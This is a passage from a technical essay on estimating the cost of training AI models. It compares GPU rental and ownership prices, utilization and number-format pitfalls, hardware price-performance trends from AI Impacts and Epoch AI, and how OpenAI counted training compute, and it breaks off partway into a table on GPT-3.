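Li's estimate also depends on the choice to price GPU time at a rent of $1.50 an hour. Epoch AI estimated that the same training run cost $1.1 million, about a quarter of Li's estimate. Epoch AI assumed 35 percent utilization, against Li's implied 25 percent, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. The hourly price accounts for a factor of 2.9, because Epoch AI used $0.52, a V100's purchase price of $9,030 divided by the hours in two years of nonstop use.

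That $0.52 covers only the card. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that a server with eight V100s cost 1.69 times as much as the eight cards alone, and adds a further 23 percent for the network that connects the servers. Together these raise the price per chip from $9,030 to about $18,800. Electricity adds only roughly 5 cents per chip-hour, based on GPT-3's 1,287 megawatt-hours, which cost about $167,000 at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

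The next table keeps GPT-3's speed at the measured 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, so the run always takes 3.55 million chip-hours.

| What the price covers | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Card only, over two years | $0.52 | $1.8 million |
| Card, server and network, over two years | $1.07 | $3.8 million |
| The same, plus electricity | $1.12 | $4.0 million |
| The same, over four years | $0.58 | $2.1 million |
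| Lambda's rent | $1.50 | $5.3 million |

A rent of $1 an hour is therefore close to the full cost of owning a V100 for two years. The table still leaves out the building, maintenance staff and interest on loans.

Large buyers probably pay less than the public price, and Epoch AI guesses that the biggest customers pay about half. That would reduce the cost over two years to the same $0.58 as keeping the hardware for four years at full price. Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its data center chips, so this is hard to check. Renters also get discounts, and in August 2022 Google Cloud took 37 percent off the price of its TPU v4 chips for a one-year commitment and 55 percent off for three years.

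Epoch AI argues that Li's estimate is at least twice the true cost to a developer because it uses an on-demand price. But Li describes the price as the lowest three-year reserved rate Lambda could find. If that is right, subtracting a long-term discount would count the discount twice. A developer who reserved the chips for three years would also need other work for them, since GPT-3 would have occupied 10,000 of them for only about two weeks.

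The lifetime of the hardware is another guess, and Epoch AI considers anything from one to four years plausible. Cottier and colleagues avoid choosing an end date. They assume that hardware loses value as better chips appear, at a rate that leaves it worth about 72 percent of its price after a year, and they charge a training run for the value lost while it runs:

price per chip-hour = value at the start of training × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

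The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware is losing value at any given moment, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The loss over a full year is 28 percent rather than 32 because the rate applies to a value that keeps shrinking. A V100 that cost $18,800 with its server and network would be worth about $13,600 after a year, so an hour of training on it would cost $0.50, compared with $0.69 when it was new.

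This method depends on number format, even though it only estimates a price. Cottier and colleagues base the depreciation rate on the long-run improvement in 32-bit performance per dollar, and note that one-time gains from tensor cores and narrower formats would make depreciation faster. Faster depreciation raises the hourly cost of a new chip, but can lower the hourly cost of an old one, which has already lost more of its value.

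On average, their estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice those based on owned hardware. Both grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.5 a year, so the choice of price affects the cost estimate for a single model much more than it affects the trend.

Buying all the hardware costs far more than either. At $18,800 each, 10,000 V100s would cost $188 million, about 50 times the $3.8 million worth of hardware that GPT-3 used up. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million for the training run. The purchase price is relevant to who can afford to enter the field, but it overstates the cost of the model because the owner can use the chips for other work afterwards.

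### From three cents per GFLOPS to FLOP per dollar

The cheapest card in AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* costs $0.03 per GFLOPS (billion FLOP/s), which works out to 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar if it runs nonstop at peak speed for three years. Cotra's biological anchors report uses about 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2020, roughly a thirtieth as much, although chips got better in between. Cotra's figure counts the computation a training run actually gets, rather than a card's theoretical peak.

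The V100 shows how such a large gap can arise. It costs $9,030 and has a tensor-core peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, which works out to 7.2 cents per GFLOPS, 2.4 times as much as AI Impacts' cheapest card. GPT-3's training used about a fifth of that peak, a second factor of 5.1. The card alone costs $0.34 an hour over three years, while the rent in the first table is $1 an hour, a third factor of 2.9. Together the three factors multiply to 36, which reduces 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar to 8.9 × 10^16, just below Cotra's figure.

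AI Impacts acknowledges that theoretical speeds range from somewhat optimistic to ten times too high, and that its card prices exclude the rest of the computer and its energy. In 2015 it found that a complete server cost 36 percent more than its four processors. The percentage is higher for the V100, partly because AI servers need expensive connections between their chips.

The hourly prices on the AI Impacts page contain an error. The page converts $0.03 per GFLOPS into $1.1 × 10^-7 per GFLOPS-hour, but dividing $0.03 by the 26,280 hours in three years gives $1.1 × 10^-6. Using the printed hourly price therefore gives 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar, which is ten times too many. The error was still there when AI Impacts updated the page in May 2021.

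The page's conclusion that renting computation costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as buying GPUs doesn't apply to rented GPUs, because the comparison used an Amazon server with CPUs, which are far slower at this kind of arithmetic. Renting a V100 at $1 an hour costs three times as much as the card's price spread over three years, and about 1.3 times as much once the server, network and electricity are included.

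### Counting the same loss twice

An achieved speed already includes utilization, so an analyst who multiplies GPT-3's measured 24.6 trillion FLOP/s by a utilization rate of one-third counts utilization twice. This lowers the speed to 8.2 trillion FLOP/s and raises the estimated cost at $1 an hour from $3.5 million to $10.6 million.

Because Li describes 28 trillion FLOP/s as theoretical, careful readers may be especially likely to make this mistake by applying a typical utilization of one-third. That would raise Li's estimate from $4.6 million to $14 million, whereas the measured speed gives $5.3 million.

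Theoretical peaks can also be mislabeled as sustained throughput. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, describes 312 trillion FLOP/s as the A100's "sustained throughput" in TF32 and multiplies it by a utilization factor. The multiplication is appropriate because 312 trillion is the chip's theoretical peak for dense operations in 16-bit formats or sparse operations in TF32. But a reader who trusts the label might leave out the utilization factor and underestimate the cost.

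Analysts can double-count idle time in a similar way. Suppose each of a company's V100s costs $1.12 for every hour the company owns it but works only 80 percent of the time. Each working hour then costs $1.40, and GPT-3's 3.55 million working hours cost $5.0 million. If the analyst also lowers the utilization from 20 to 16 percent to allow for the idle time, the estimate rises to $6.2 million. An estimate based on rent shouldn't add idle hours, since the rent already covers them.

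Time lost during a training run can be counted twice by mistake. Glenn Lockwood's page *OPT 175B* describes a model that Meta trained on about 1,000 A100s as a counterpart to GPT-3. The run took 4.30 × 10^23 operations, and each chip ran at 147 trillion FLOP/s, which works out to about 813,000 chip-hours. Training lasted between 56 and 63 days, so the job was running 52 to 59 percent of the time. Over 56 days, 1,024 chips add up to 1.38 million chip-hours, and somebody renting them would pay for all of those hours, including the lost time. Dividing that total by 59 percent to correct for downtime would count the lost time again and give 2.3 million.

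GPT-3's published figures seem to leave out downtime. Patterson and colleagues report 10,000 chips, 14.8 days and 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which multiply to almost exactly the reported total of 3.14 × 10^23 operations, leaving no time for failures or restarts. They list the speed and operation count as measured by OpenAI, but not the duration, so the 14.8 days were probably calculated from the other numbers. If GPT-3's job had run only 59 percent of the time, its cost at $1 an hour per chip would have been $6.0 million instead of $3.5 million.

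### A checklist for cost figures

1. Look up the assumed speed on the chip's datasheet. If it appears there, it is a peak, whatever the author calls it, and the estimate needs a utilization factor.
2. Check the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses the theoretical 32-bit peak, and warns that modern training typically uses faster, lower-precision formats.
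3. Work backward to the utilization. Li's $4.66 million at $1.50 an hour implies 28 trillion FLOP/s, or 25 percent of the card's tensor-core peak, which is believable for a large language model. A result of 3 percent or 90 percent would need an explanation.
4. Find out what the price covers. Our World in Data counts only the purchase price, without electricity, cooling or infrastructure. For purchased hardware, look for the assumed lifetime as well.
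5. Check whether the hours include downtime, and whether the price already covers it.
6. Separate the final training run from the rest of the work. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, and that research staff account for 29 to 49 percent of the total cost for the four models they studied.
7. Use chip-hours if they are available. Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges are wide, but the calculation needs no peak speed, number format or utilization.

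## Hardware price trends built on peak figures

Using the wrong figure for chip speed can make a cost estimate for a single training run several times too high or too low. It distorts a price trend only if utilization changes over the years or the analyst changes number formats partway through. If every chip since 2006 had reached 30 percent of its peak, the price per useful operation would have fallen exactly as fast as the price per peak operation.

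### Two series from AI Impacts

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) compared launch prices with peak single-precision speeds for graphics chips (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD and for Intel's Xeon Phi processors. Most of the data came from Wikipedia's tables, and many chips were left out because they had no listed price. Judging from its chart, AI Impacts estimated recent progress at between half an order of magnitude (about threefold) in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten. At that rate, the price of computing falls tenfold every 10 to 16 years, much slower than the tenfold fall every four years that AI Impacts gives for the previous quarter century.

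Over five years, the same chips had become markedly worse at double precision. AI Impacts disregarded this, guessing that manufacturers were giving up double-precision speed for single-precision speed. That was probably right, but single precision was about to lose out in the same way to 16-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia had introduced tensor cores a few months earlier. In February 2018 a reader asked on the AI Impacts page why manufacturers shouldn't report FLOPS in a narrower format if that format works for machine learning.

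The group's 2020 page, whose primary author was Asya Bergal, tracked three speeds separately: single precision, half precision on ordinary units, and "half-precision FMA", which includes tensor cores. Bergal used launch prices, and also market prices from Passmark, a benchmarking site that seems to take them from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. The Passmark data had 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. The speeds were all theoretical peaks, and the prices excluded electricity and other running costs.

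To find the trend in market prices, Bergal first removed the lowest 5 percent of prices as probable flukes. She then took the GPU with the lowest price per unit of peak speed in each 10-day period (30 days for half precision) and fitted an exponential curve, with all prices in 2019 dollars.

| Peak speed | Period | Yearly fall in market price | Years for a tenfold fall | 95% interval | Years for a tenfold fall, launch prices |
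|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 2011–2020 | 13% | 17 | 16.3–18.1 | 12.5 (from 2007) |
| Half precision | 2015–2020 | 21% | 10 | 8.8–11 | 8 (from 2014) |
| Half-precision FMA | 2015–2020 | 40% | 4.5 | 4–5.2 | 4 (from 2014) |

Bergal preferred the market prices because they are closer to what people paid, and her summary rounds the 4.5 years to 5. The most quoted figures are therefore 17, 10 and 5 years. The single-precision data start four years before the data for the other two figures. The page gives no single-precision trend for 2015 to 2020, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between 17 and 10 years comes from the format rather than the dates.

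Dates explain less of the gap between launch and market prices in single precision. Starting the launch-price series in 2011 instead of 2007 raises its figure from 12.5 years to only 13.5. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from old cards getting cheaper. AMD's Radeon HD 5850 launched at $259 but cost about $185 by March 2011, so the market series starts from a lower price and has less room to fall. At the start of 2011, its cheapest price per FLOP/s was about 26 percent below the cheapest launch price. If both series ended at the same price, that difference alone would raise the figure from 13.5 years to about 17.

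The half-precision figures are also inconsistent. For 2015 and 2016, before cryptocurrency miners pushed up GPU prices, AI Impacts gives a fall of 14 percent a year and says this would mean a tenfold fall in about 8 years. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take about 15 years. If the 14 percent is correct, half precision was getting cheaper hardly any faster than single precision before the price rise.

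AI Impacts also offered a $20 bounty to a Facebook group of about 750 people for any card that beat its $0.03 minimum from 2017, and after two months nobody had claimed it.

### Real progress or a one-time gain

After 20 years, a dollar would buy about 15 times as much peak speed at the 17-year rate and 10,000 times as much at the 5-year rate. Which rate to use in a forecast depends on whether the faster trend reflects continuing progress or a single change in how Nvidia divides up its chips.

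Bergal suggested the second explanation for half precision, calling it a possible "catching up" effect. Units for one kind of arithmetic leave less room on a chip for others, a tradeoff that three people, including an Nvidia employee, had described to AI Impacts. Narrow formats also need far less circuitry, and *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) describes the 16-bit format as essential to making the first tensor cores affordable. Moving chip space from wide units to narrow ones raises low-precision speed quickly even if the underlying technology hardly improves, but a manufacturer can move the same space only once.

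The size of the gain fits this explanation well. At their 17-year rate, single-precision prices would have fallen about 2-fold from 2015 to 2020, while half-precision prices fell 3.2-fold and FMA prices 13-fold. Half precision therefore gained an extra factor of 1.6, and FMA an extra factor of 6.6. For Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card from 2018, Epoch AI lists peaks of 13 trillion FLOP/s in single precision, 27 trillion in half precision on ordinary units and 110 trillion on tensor cores. The two half-precision peaks are about 2 and 8 times the single-precision peak. New 16-bit hardware on one generation of cards is therefore enough to explain why both trends were faster than the single-precision one.

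A one-time gain can still be real for people who train AI models, although peak figures exaggerate it. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) notes that deep learning applications don't get the theoretical speedup from tensor cores in practice, and adjusts the peak figures using measured results published by Nvidia. GPT-3's training run gives a rough idea of the discrepancy. A V100's tensor-core peak is 8 times its single-precision peak, but OpenAI got 24.6 trillion FLOP/s from each chip, which is 4.7 times what a single-precision run would have reached at a third of its peak.

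*A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (2020) puts tensor cores at 12 times the half-precision peak of the previous generation, but this seems to confuse half precision with single precision. The V100's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s is about 12 times the single-precision peak of its predecessor, the P100, but only 6 times the P100's half-precision peak of 21 trillion. The survey also reports that applications run up to 4 times as fast on tensor cores as in ordinary half precision on the same chip. That equals the ratio of the two theoretical peaks, so it is presumably a best case.

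Growth in later years is the best evidence that the trend was not entirely a one-time gain. Pilz and colleagues studied AI supercomputers from 2019 to March 2025, when 16-bit tensor cores were already standard on Nvidia's leading chips. Performance per dollar in 16-bit formats still grew by 36 percent a year, or tenfold every 7.5 years. That is much slower than AI Impacts' tenfold every 5 years but much faster than tenfold every 17. Some of this growth may be a continuation of the one-time gain, since Nvidia has kept favoring tensor cores over ordinary units, but all of it is real progress for a buyer who trains models in 16-bit formats.

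### How one jump bends a short trend

Cards with tensor cores were not sold before 2017, so the FMA series uses ordinary half-precision speeds for older cards and tensor-core speeds for newer ones. This creates a jump in the series where it switches between them. AI Impacts estimates that some cards with tensor cores improved on existing prices by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold.

In the launch-price data, FMA prices fell 46 percent a year, or nearly 12-fold over four years. Without the jump, they would have fallen 3.7-fold. At that slower rate, a tenfold fall takes 7 years instead of 4, close to the 8 years that Bergal found for ordinary half precision.

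Even this may leave in some of the jump, because a fitted line exaggerates a jump near the middle of the data. If the data points are evenly spaced in time, and both the slope and the jump are in orders of magnitude, then:

added slope = 1.5 × size of jump ÷ length of record

A jump of 0.5 orders of magnitude in the middle of a four-year record adds 0.19 orders of magnitude a year to the fitted slope. Without the jump, the fitted slope of 0.27 would be only 0.08, or a tenfold fall every 12 or 13 years. In a 20-year record with the same underlying trend, the jump would add less than 0.04 a year, giving a tenfold fall every 8.5 years. The apparent rate of progress can therefore be more than twice as high in the shorter record.

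The narrow 95 percent interval of 4 to 5.2 years does not account for the effect of the jump. AI Impacts calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to random samples of the data. The samples come from the same few years and the same few cards, so nearly all of them contain the jump. Epoch AI makes a similar criticism in its 2022 analysis, noting that the FMA trend is based on 9 data points.

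### Epoch AI's series

For that analysis, Epoch AI merged two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It fitted a line through all of them, whereas AI Impacts had followed only the cheapest. Single-precision FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72. That is a tenfold increase every 8.2 years, about twice as fast as AI Impacts' headline rate for the same number format.

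The choice of cards explains part of the difference. When Epoch AI kept only the GPU with the best price-performance in each month, the time for a tenfold improvement rose to 9.8 years, compared with 12.5 years for AI Impacts' launch prices. For 26 GPUs that researchers used to train well-known AI models, the time fell to 6.9 years. Epoch AI thinks this figure may partly reflect researchers buying better GPUs over time, rather than faster progress in the hardware. Even with the format fixed at FP32, published estimates range from about 7 to 17 years.

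For the 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.30 years (95 percent interval 1.69 to 3.62), not significantly different from 2.46. Bergal's FMA series shows a tenfold price fall every 4.5 years, or a doubling every 1.4 years. That is outside Epoch AI's interval, so the two results conflict, although the 1.8 years that Epoch AI attributes to Bergal would be inside it. The most likely reason for the conflict is that Epoch AI's 16-bit speeds are mostly for ordinary units, which are only about twice as fast at 16-bit as at single precision.

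Epoch AI also removed the 16-bit speeds of 20 GPUs, which it suspected were errors because they were about 60 times slower than the 32-bit speeds. Some of those figures may have been genuine, since Nvidia gave many of its 2016 consumer cards very little 16-bit hardware. If so, removing them hid some of the extent to which 16-bit speeds caught up with 32-bit speeds.

The next analysis, published by Epoch AI in November 2023, dealt with tensor cores directly. It compared each chip's speed in narrow formats with its own FP32 speed instead of fitting a single trend through several formats. The average gain was about 5-fold for TF32, 8-fold for 16-bit formats, 13-fold for 8-bit integers and 18-fold for 4-bit integers. Epoch AI describes these gains as equal to 3 to 9 years of FP32 progress, but with its doubling time of 2.3 years they come to between 5 and 10 years.

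This approach makes forecasting easier because it separates the steady trend from the jumps. An analyst can extrapolate the trend and decide separately whether to expect more jumps. The approach also shows how much the number format affects which chip looks cheapest. AMD's RX 7900 XTX had the best FP32 price-performance of any card in the dataset, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better in 4-bit integers.

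Epoch AI has since published a chart that separates peak speeds by format and shows 16-bit performance growing 36 percent a year, but its FP16 series mixes speeds from ordinary units and tensor cores. It lists the H100 at 130 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of its ordinary units, and the newer B200 at 2,200 trillion, a tensor-core speed. These figures imply a 17-fold gain in one generation, but the gain on tensor cores alone was 2.2-fold. A few such points among dozens may not change the trend much, but they come at the end of the series, where they have the most influence on a fitted line.

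In 2026 Epoch AI weighted each chip's operations by their number of bits, as US export rules do. It also weighted chips by how much buyers spent on them, so chips that sold poorly had little effect on the result. By this measure, performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. But this record is also short and contains a jump. Average performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

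The 49 percent figure also depends on whose prices are used. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what they pay their manufacturing partners. This is a sensible way to measure what the chips' owners spend, but it makes Google's TPU v6e look nearly 6 times as cost-effective as an H100, and an outside buyer would probably not get the TPU for what Google pays.

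### Huang's law and the case against mixing formats

Huang's law is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who originally described a 25-fold improvement every five years. In 2024, Nvidia presented a faster version, a 1,000-fold gain over the eight years from the P100 to the B200. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* gives the P100's figure as 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and the B200's as 20,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity.

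Most of that gain disappears in a like-for-like comparison. Without sparsity, the 20,000 becomes 10,000. Moving from FP4 to FP8 halves it again, and moving to a 16-bit format halves it once more, leaving 2,500 trillion. The gain from 19 to 2,500 is about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year instead of 138. About another factor of 4 comes from comparing ordinary units on the older chip with tensor cores on the newer one, judging by the V100, which has both. That leaves a 33-fold gain, or 55 percent a year. *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2022) found that peak speeds within any one format had improved by at most 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32-fold, in ten years.

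Huang's law also does not account for price. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the bit-weighted performance of the P100 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a paper from a group at MIT, covers 102 of these chips from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit speed grew 62 percent a year, and 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41 percent. For 32-bit formats the rates were 51 and 31 percent. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, unlike those of AI Impacts, so growth per dollar would be somewhat faster in real terms. The price trends leave out about a third of the chips because the group couldn't find reliable prices for them.

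Their criticism of Huang's law is convincing, but their own trends mix formats too. For chips released before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, the 16-bit trend uses FP32 speeds. This is reasonable, because anyone who ran 16-bit calculations on those chips got 32-bit speed at best. The 32-bit trend switches in 2020 from FP32 on ordinary units to the narrower TF32 on tensor cores. On the A100, that switch alone raises peak speed by a factor of 8.

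The group argues that tensor cores and ordinary units belong in a single trend because they compete for the same space on the chip. Epoch AI separates them, which the group says partly explains why it finds 62 percent annual growth and Epoch AI finds 36 percent. The formula for a jump in the middle of a record supports this. An eightfold jump halfway through 18 years adds about 19 percent a year to a fitted line, and dividing that out of 62 percent growth leaves 36 percent. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the same correction reduces growth in performance per dollar from 41 percent to 18 percent, well below Epoch AI's 30 percent.

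Whether to pool the units depends on the purpose. The pooled trend seems better for a history of what Nvidia's customers could buy, since the jump happened and customers benefited. Using it to forecast assumes that similar jumps will keep coming, and the same researchers doubt that number formats can keep getting narrower.

The next table converts the main results to years per tenfold improvement in peak performance per dollar.

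| Source | Hardware | Format | Period | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (2017) | Cheapest GPUs at launch | FP32 | to 2017 | 10–16 |
| AI Impacts (2020) | Cheapest GPUs on the market | FP32 | 2011–2020 | 17 |
| AI Impacts (2020) | Cheapest GPUs on the market | FP16, ordinary units | 2015–2020 | 10 |
| AI Impacts (2020) | Cheapest GPUs on the market | FP16, including tensor cores | 2015–2020 | 4.5 |
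| Epoch AI (2022) | 470 GPUs | FP32 | 2006–2021 | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI (2022) | 91 GPUs | FP16 | to 2021 | 7.6 |
| *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* | Nvidia data center GPUs | FP32, then TF32 | 2007–2025 | 8.5 |
| *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* | Nvidia data center GPUs | FP32, then FP16 | 2007–2025 | 6.7 |
| Pilz and colleagues | AI supercomputers | 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 7.5 |
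| Pilz and colleagues | AI supercomputers | Fastest available | 2019–2025 | 5.6 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | AI chips, weighted by spending | Bit-weighted | 2023–2025 | 5.8 |

The two rows from Pilz and colleagues show the effect of mixing formats most clearly, because the researchers and the period are the same. Using each machine's fastest format raises growth from 36 to 51 percent a year and shortens the tenfold time by about two years. For 16-bit training, a tenfold time of 7 or 8 years seems the most reasonable estimate. The 17-year figure is an outlier because it tracks a format that AI developers were abandoning, and the 4.5-year figure is an outlier because of a single jump.

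### Whether utilization kept up

Every row in the table uses peak speeds. The price of useful computation also depends on utilization:

growth in useful FLOP per dollar = growth in peak FLOP per dollar × growth in utilization

In 2017 AI Impacts assumed, based on its impression, that actual performance falls short of peak by a roughly constant factor. Its one piece of supporting evidence came from Passmark, which publishes GPU scores from its own benchmark. Archived copies of the rankings showed performance per dollar doubling every 3.7 years, or growing tenfold every 12 years, which is within the 10-to-16-year range for tenfold growth based on peak speeds. But AI Impacts knew little about what the benchmark measured, and a general GPU test from before tensor cores became common doesn't show how well AI training has used the chips released since.

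Researchers still have good reason to use peak speeds, because manufacturers publish them for nearly every chip and no single AI benchmark covers 2007 to 2025. Epoch AI treats the peak as an upper bound and a standard basis for comparison, and puts utilization in AI training at 20 to 70 percent. The top of that range is 3.5 times the bottom, a difference equal to about four and a half years of progress at the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2022.

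Measured training runs suggest that utilization has both risen and fallen. From GPT-3's V100s to an H100 running at 40 percent utilization, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, peak 16-bit speed grew 8-fold but achieved speed grew 16-fold. From that H100 to the B300s that trained Beam, peak speed grew 2.5-fold but achieved speed grew only 1.3-fold. A price series based on peak speed would have understated progress by half in the first case and overstated it nearly twofold in the second. The models have very different designs, though, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the hardware.

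Slow growth in memory bandwidth is one reason to expect utilization to fall. In the data from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8 percent a year, or tenfold every 31 years. A job limited entirely by memory bandwidth, such as generating text for a single user, would have become cheaper at that rate rather than tenfold every 6.7 years, the rate for peak 16-bit speed. Better connections between chips can raise utilization, and Li estimates that capacity for agentic inference has recently grown faster than peak 8-bit speed.

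## How training compute has been counted

For its 2018 analysis, the best-known record of how much computation goes into training AI models, OpenAI tried to estimate the operations each training run actually performed, whereas price trends use peak speeds. It counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever its precision. Both choices are sensible, but they make the record hard to combine with a price series based on peak 32-bit speeds.

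### OpenAI's two methods

OpenAI counted operations from the network's design when it had enough detail, as it did for most of the papers it used:

training FLOP = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

The factors of 2 and 3 account for multiply-adds and the backward pass, as in the 6-FLOP rule. For the image-recognition network ResNet, 11.4 billion multiply-adds, 1.2 million images and 128 passes give about 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP.

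For the other papers, OpenAI multiplied GPU time by peak speed and an assumed utilization, usually 33 percent for GPUs and 17 percent for CPUs. It based these defaults on its own experience and aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

OpenAI published both calculations for five projects: two image-recognition networks (AlexNet and VGG), a translation system (Seq2Seq), a speech recognizer (DeepSpeech2) and an automated search for better network designs. Dividing the operation count by the number of operations the GPUs could have performed at peak gives each project's implied utilization.

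| Project | Operations counted from the design | GPU time × peak speed | Utilization OpenAI assumed | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 33% | 31% |
| Seq2Seq | 7.3 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 33% | 30% |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 33% | 32% |
| DeepSpeech2 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.1 × 10^19 | 50% | 63% |
| Neural architecture search | 1.9 × 10^21 | 8.1 × 10^21 | 33% | 24% |

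A default utilization of one third was good on average, although it would have been nearly twofold too low for DeepSpeech2. The close match for Seq2Seq may be an accident, because the factors OpenAI lists for it multiply to 1.1 × 10^19 rather than 7.3 × 10^18, which would make the implied utilization 46 percent. AI Impacts republished the trend a day after OpenAI published it, and noted that it had not verified the calculations.

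Errors of this size hardly affect OpenAI's main finding that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings. If the last estimate in the series were three times too high, there would be between 16 and 17 doublings, and the doubling time would be 3.7 months.

The number format wasn't a problem for these five projects either. Their GPUs came out before Nvidia added fast 16-bit arithmetic, so the 32-bit peak was the only sensible one to use. But other people kept assuming 33 percent utilization for newer chips with very different peaks. A calculation in the discussion of the LessWrong post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* applies it to AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II. It multiplies 12 agents by 44 days, 32 boards of Google's TPU v3 chips, 420 trillion FLOP/s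 per board and 33 percent, and gets 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. TPUs multiply in BF16, a 16-bit format, so the 33 percent here is a share of a 16-bit peak. The result would be 1.2 × 10^23 at GPT-3's 20 percent, and 2.8 × 10^23 at the 46 percent that Google later reported for PaLM.

### Combining the compute series with a price series

OpenAI's series doesn't show how much of the growth in compute came from better hardware and how much from bigger budgets. Working that out requires a price series:

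growth in spending = growth in training compute ÷ growth in FLOP per dollar

Spending is whatever remains after the analyst accounts for hardware, so any hardware progress that the price series misses looks like extra spending.

*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combined the two series in this way. It took its hardware trend from AI Impacts' 2017 estimate that prices fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which it converted to a halving about every four years. It also cited Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who calculated that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest projects. Carey concluded that companies were mostly just spending more, and the post projected that even the largest could keep up the trend for no more than about two and a half years.

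OpenAI's series counted operations performed in any format, while AI Impacts' price series used 32-bit peaks. Constant utilization doesn't affect a growth rate, but this difference in format does once developers move to tensor cores. The speed of tensor cores raises the number of operations performed but doesn't appear in a 32-bit price series.

GPT-3's training took about 670,000 times as many operations as AlexNet's. AlexNet used two GTX 580 cards, each with a 32-bit peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, for about 264 chip-hours in total. GPT-3 used 3.55 million V100 chip-hours, 13,400 times as many. The remaining factor of 50 comes from higher achieved speed per chip. An analyst who didn't know the chip-hours would have to infer them from a series of chip speeds.

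| Measure of speed | Growth from GTX 580 to V100 | Implied growth in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit peak | 9.9-fold | 67,000-fold |
| Fastest peak, including tensor cores | 79-fold | 8,400-fold |
| Achieved speed | 50-fold | 13,400-fold |

The 79-fold gain in peak speed consists of a 9.9-fold gain in 32-bit arithmetic and an 8-fold gain from moving to 16-bit tensor cores. A series that counts only the 32-bit gain overestimates the growth in chip-hours by a factor of five, or about 22 percent a year over the eight years between the two models. Using the full 79-fold gain underestimates that growth by a factor of 1.6, because utilization fell from 31 to 20 percent. Spending grew by more than chip-hours did, since a V100 cost much more per hour than a GTX 580, but any spending estimate based on the overestimated chip-hours has the same fivefold error.

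In the comments on *On AI and Compute*, the author conceded a related mistake. The post had treated Carey's figures as prices for AI chips, but they were for general-purpose chips. The author now expected faster progress in AI chips for a while. But at the rate of growth OpenAI found, even an eightfold gain in hardware wouldn't change the post's forecast much, because three doublings would let companies keep up the trend for about ten more months on the same budget.

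### Epoch AI's defaults

In its guide, Epoch AI builds on OpenAI's two methods and also prefers to count operations from the model's design. If an analyst has to use GPU time, Epoch AI suggests assuming 30 percent utilization for large language models and 40 percent for other networks. The figure for large language models is lower because they move more data between chips.

The guide's advice on number formats depends on the model's date and developer. Researchers rarely used FP16 before 2019, so the guide assumes FP32 for earlier work. For later academic work, it recommends looking up the default format of the software used. Epoch AI asked a few PhD students how they trained their models, and most made no effort to optimize the run. Large companies have engineers who can optimize training and large bills that give them a reason to, so the guide assumes their largest models used the fastest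 16-bit format.

Under these rules, the estimate for iGPT-L, the OpenAI image model that Epoch AI estimated from 2,500 V100-days, uses the tensor-core peak and comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It would be 1.0 × 10^21 with the 32-bit peak and 2.0 × 10^21 with the ordinary 16-bit peak, so choosing the wrong format can change the estimate eightfold. Assuming too slow a chip makes an estimate of compute from known chip-hours too low, but makes an estimate of cost from a known number of operations too high.

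We can test the guide's defaults on GPT-3. In the table, we multiply the model's 3.55 million chip-hours by each of three possible values for the chip's peak FLOP/s and by the guide's default utilization of 30 percent.

| Peak assumed | Trillion FLOP/s | Estimated training FLOP | Compared with the real 3.14 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
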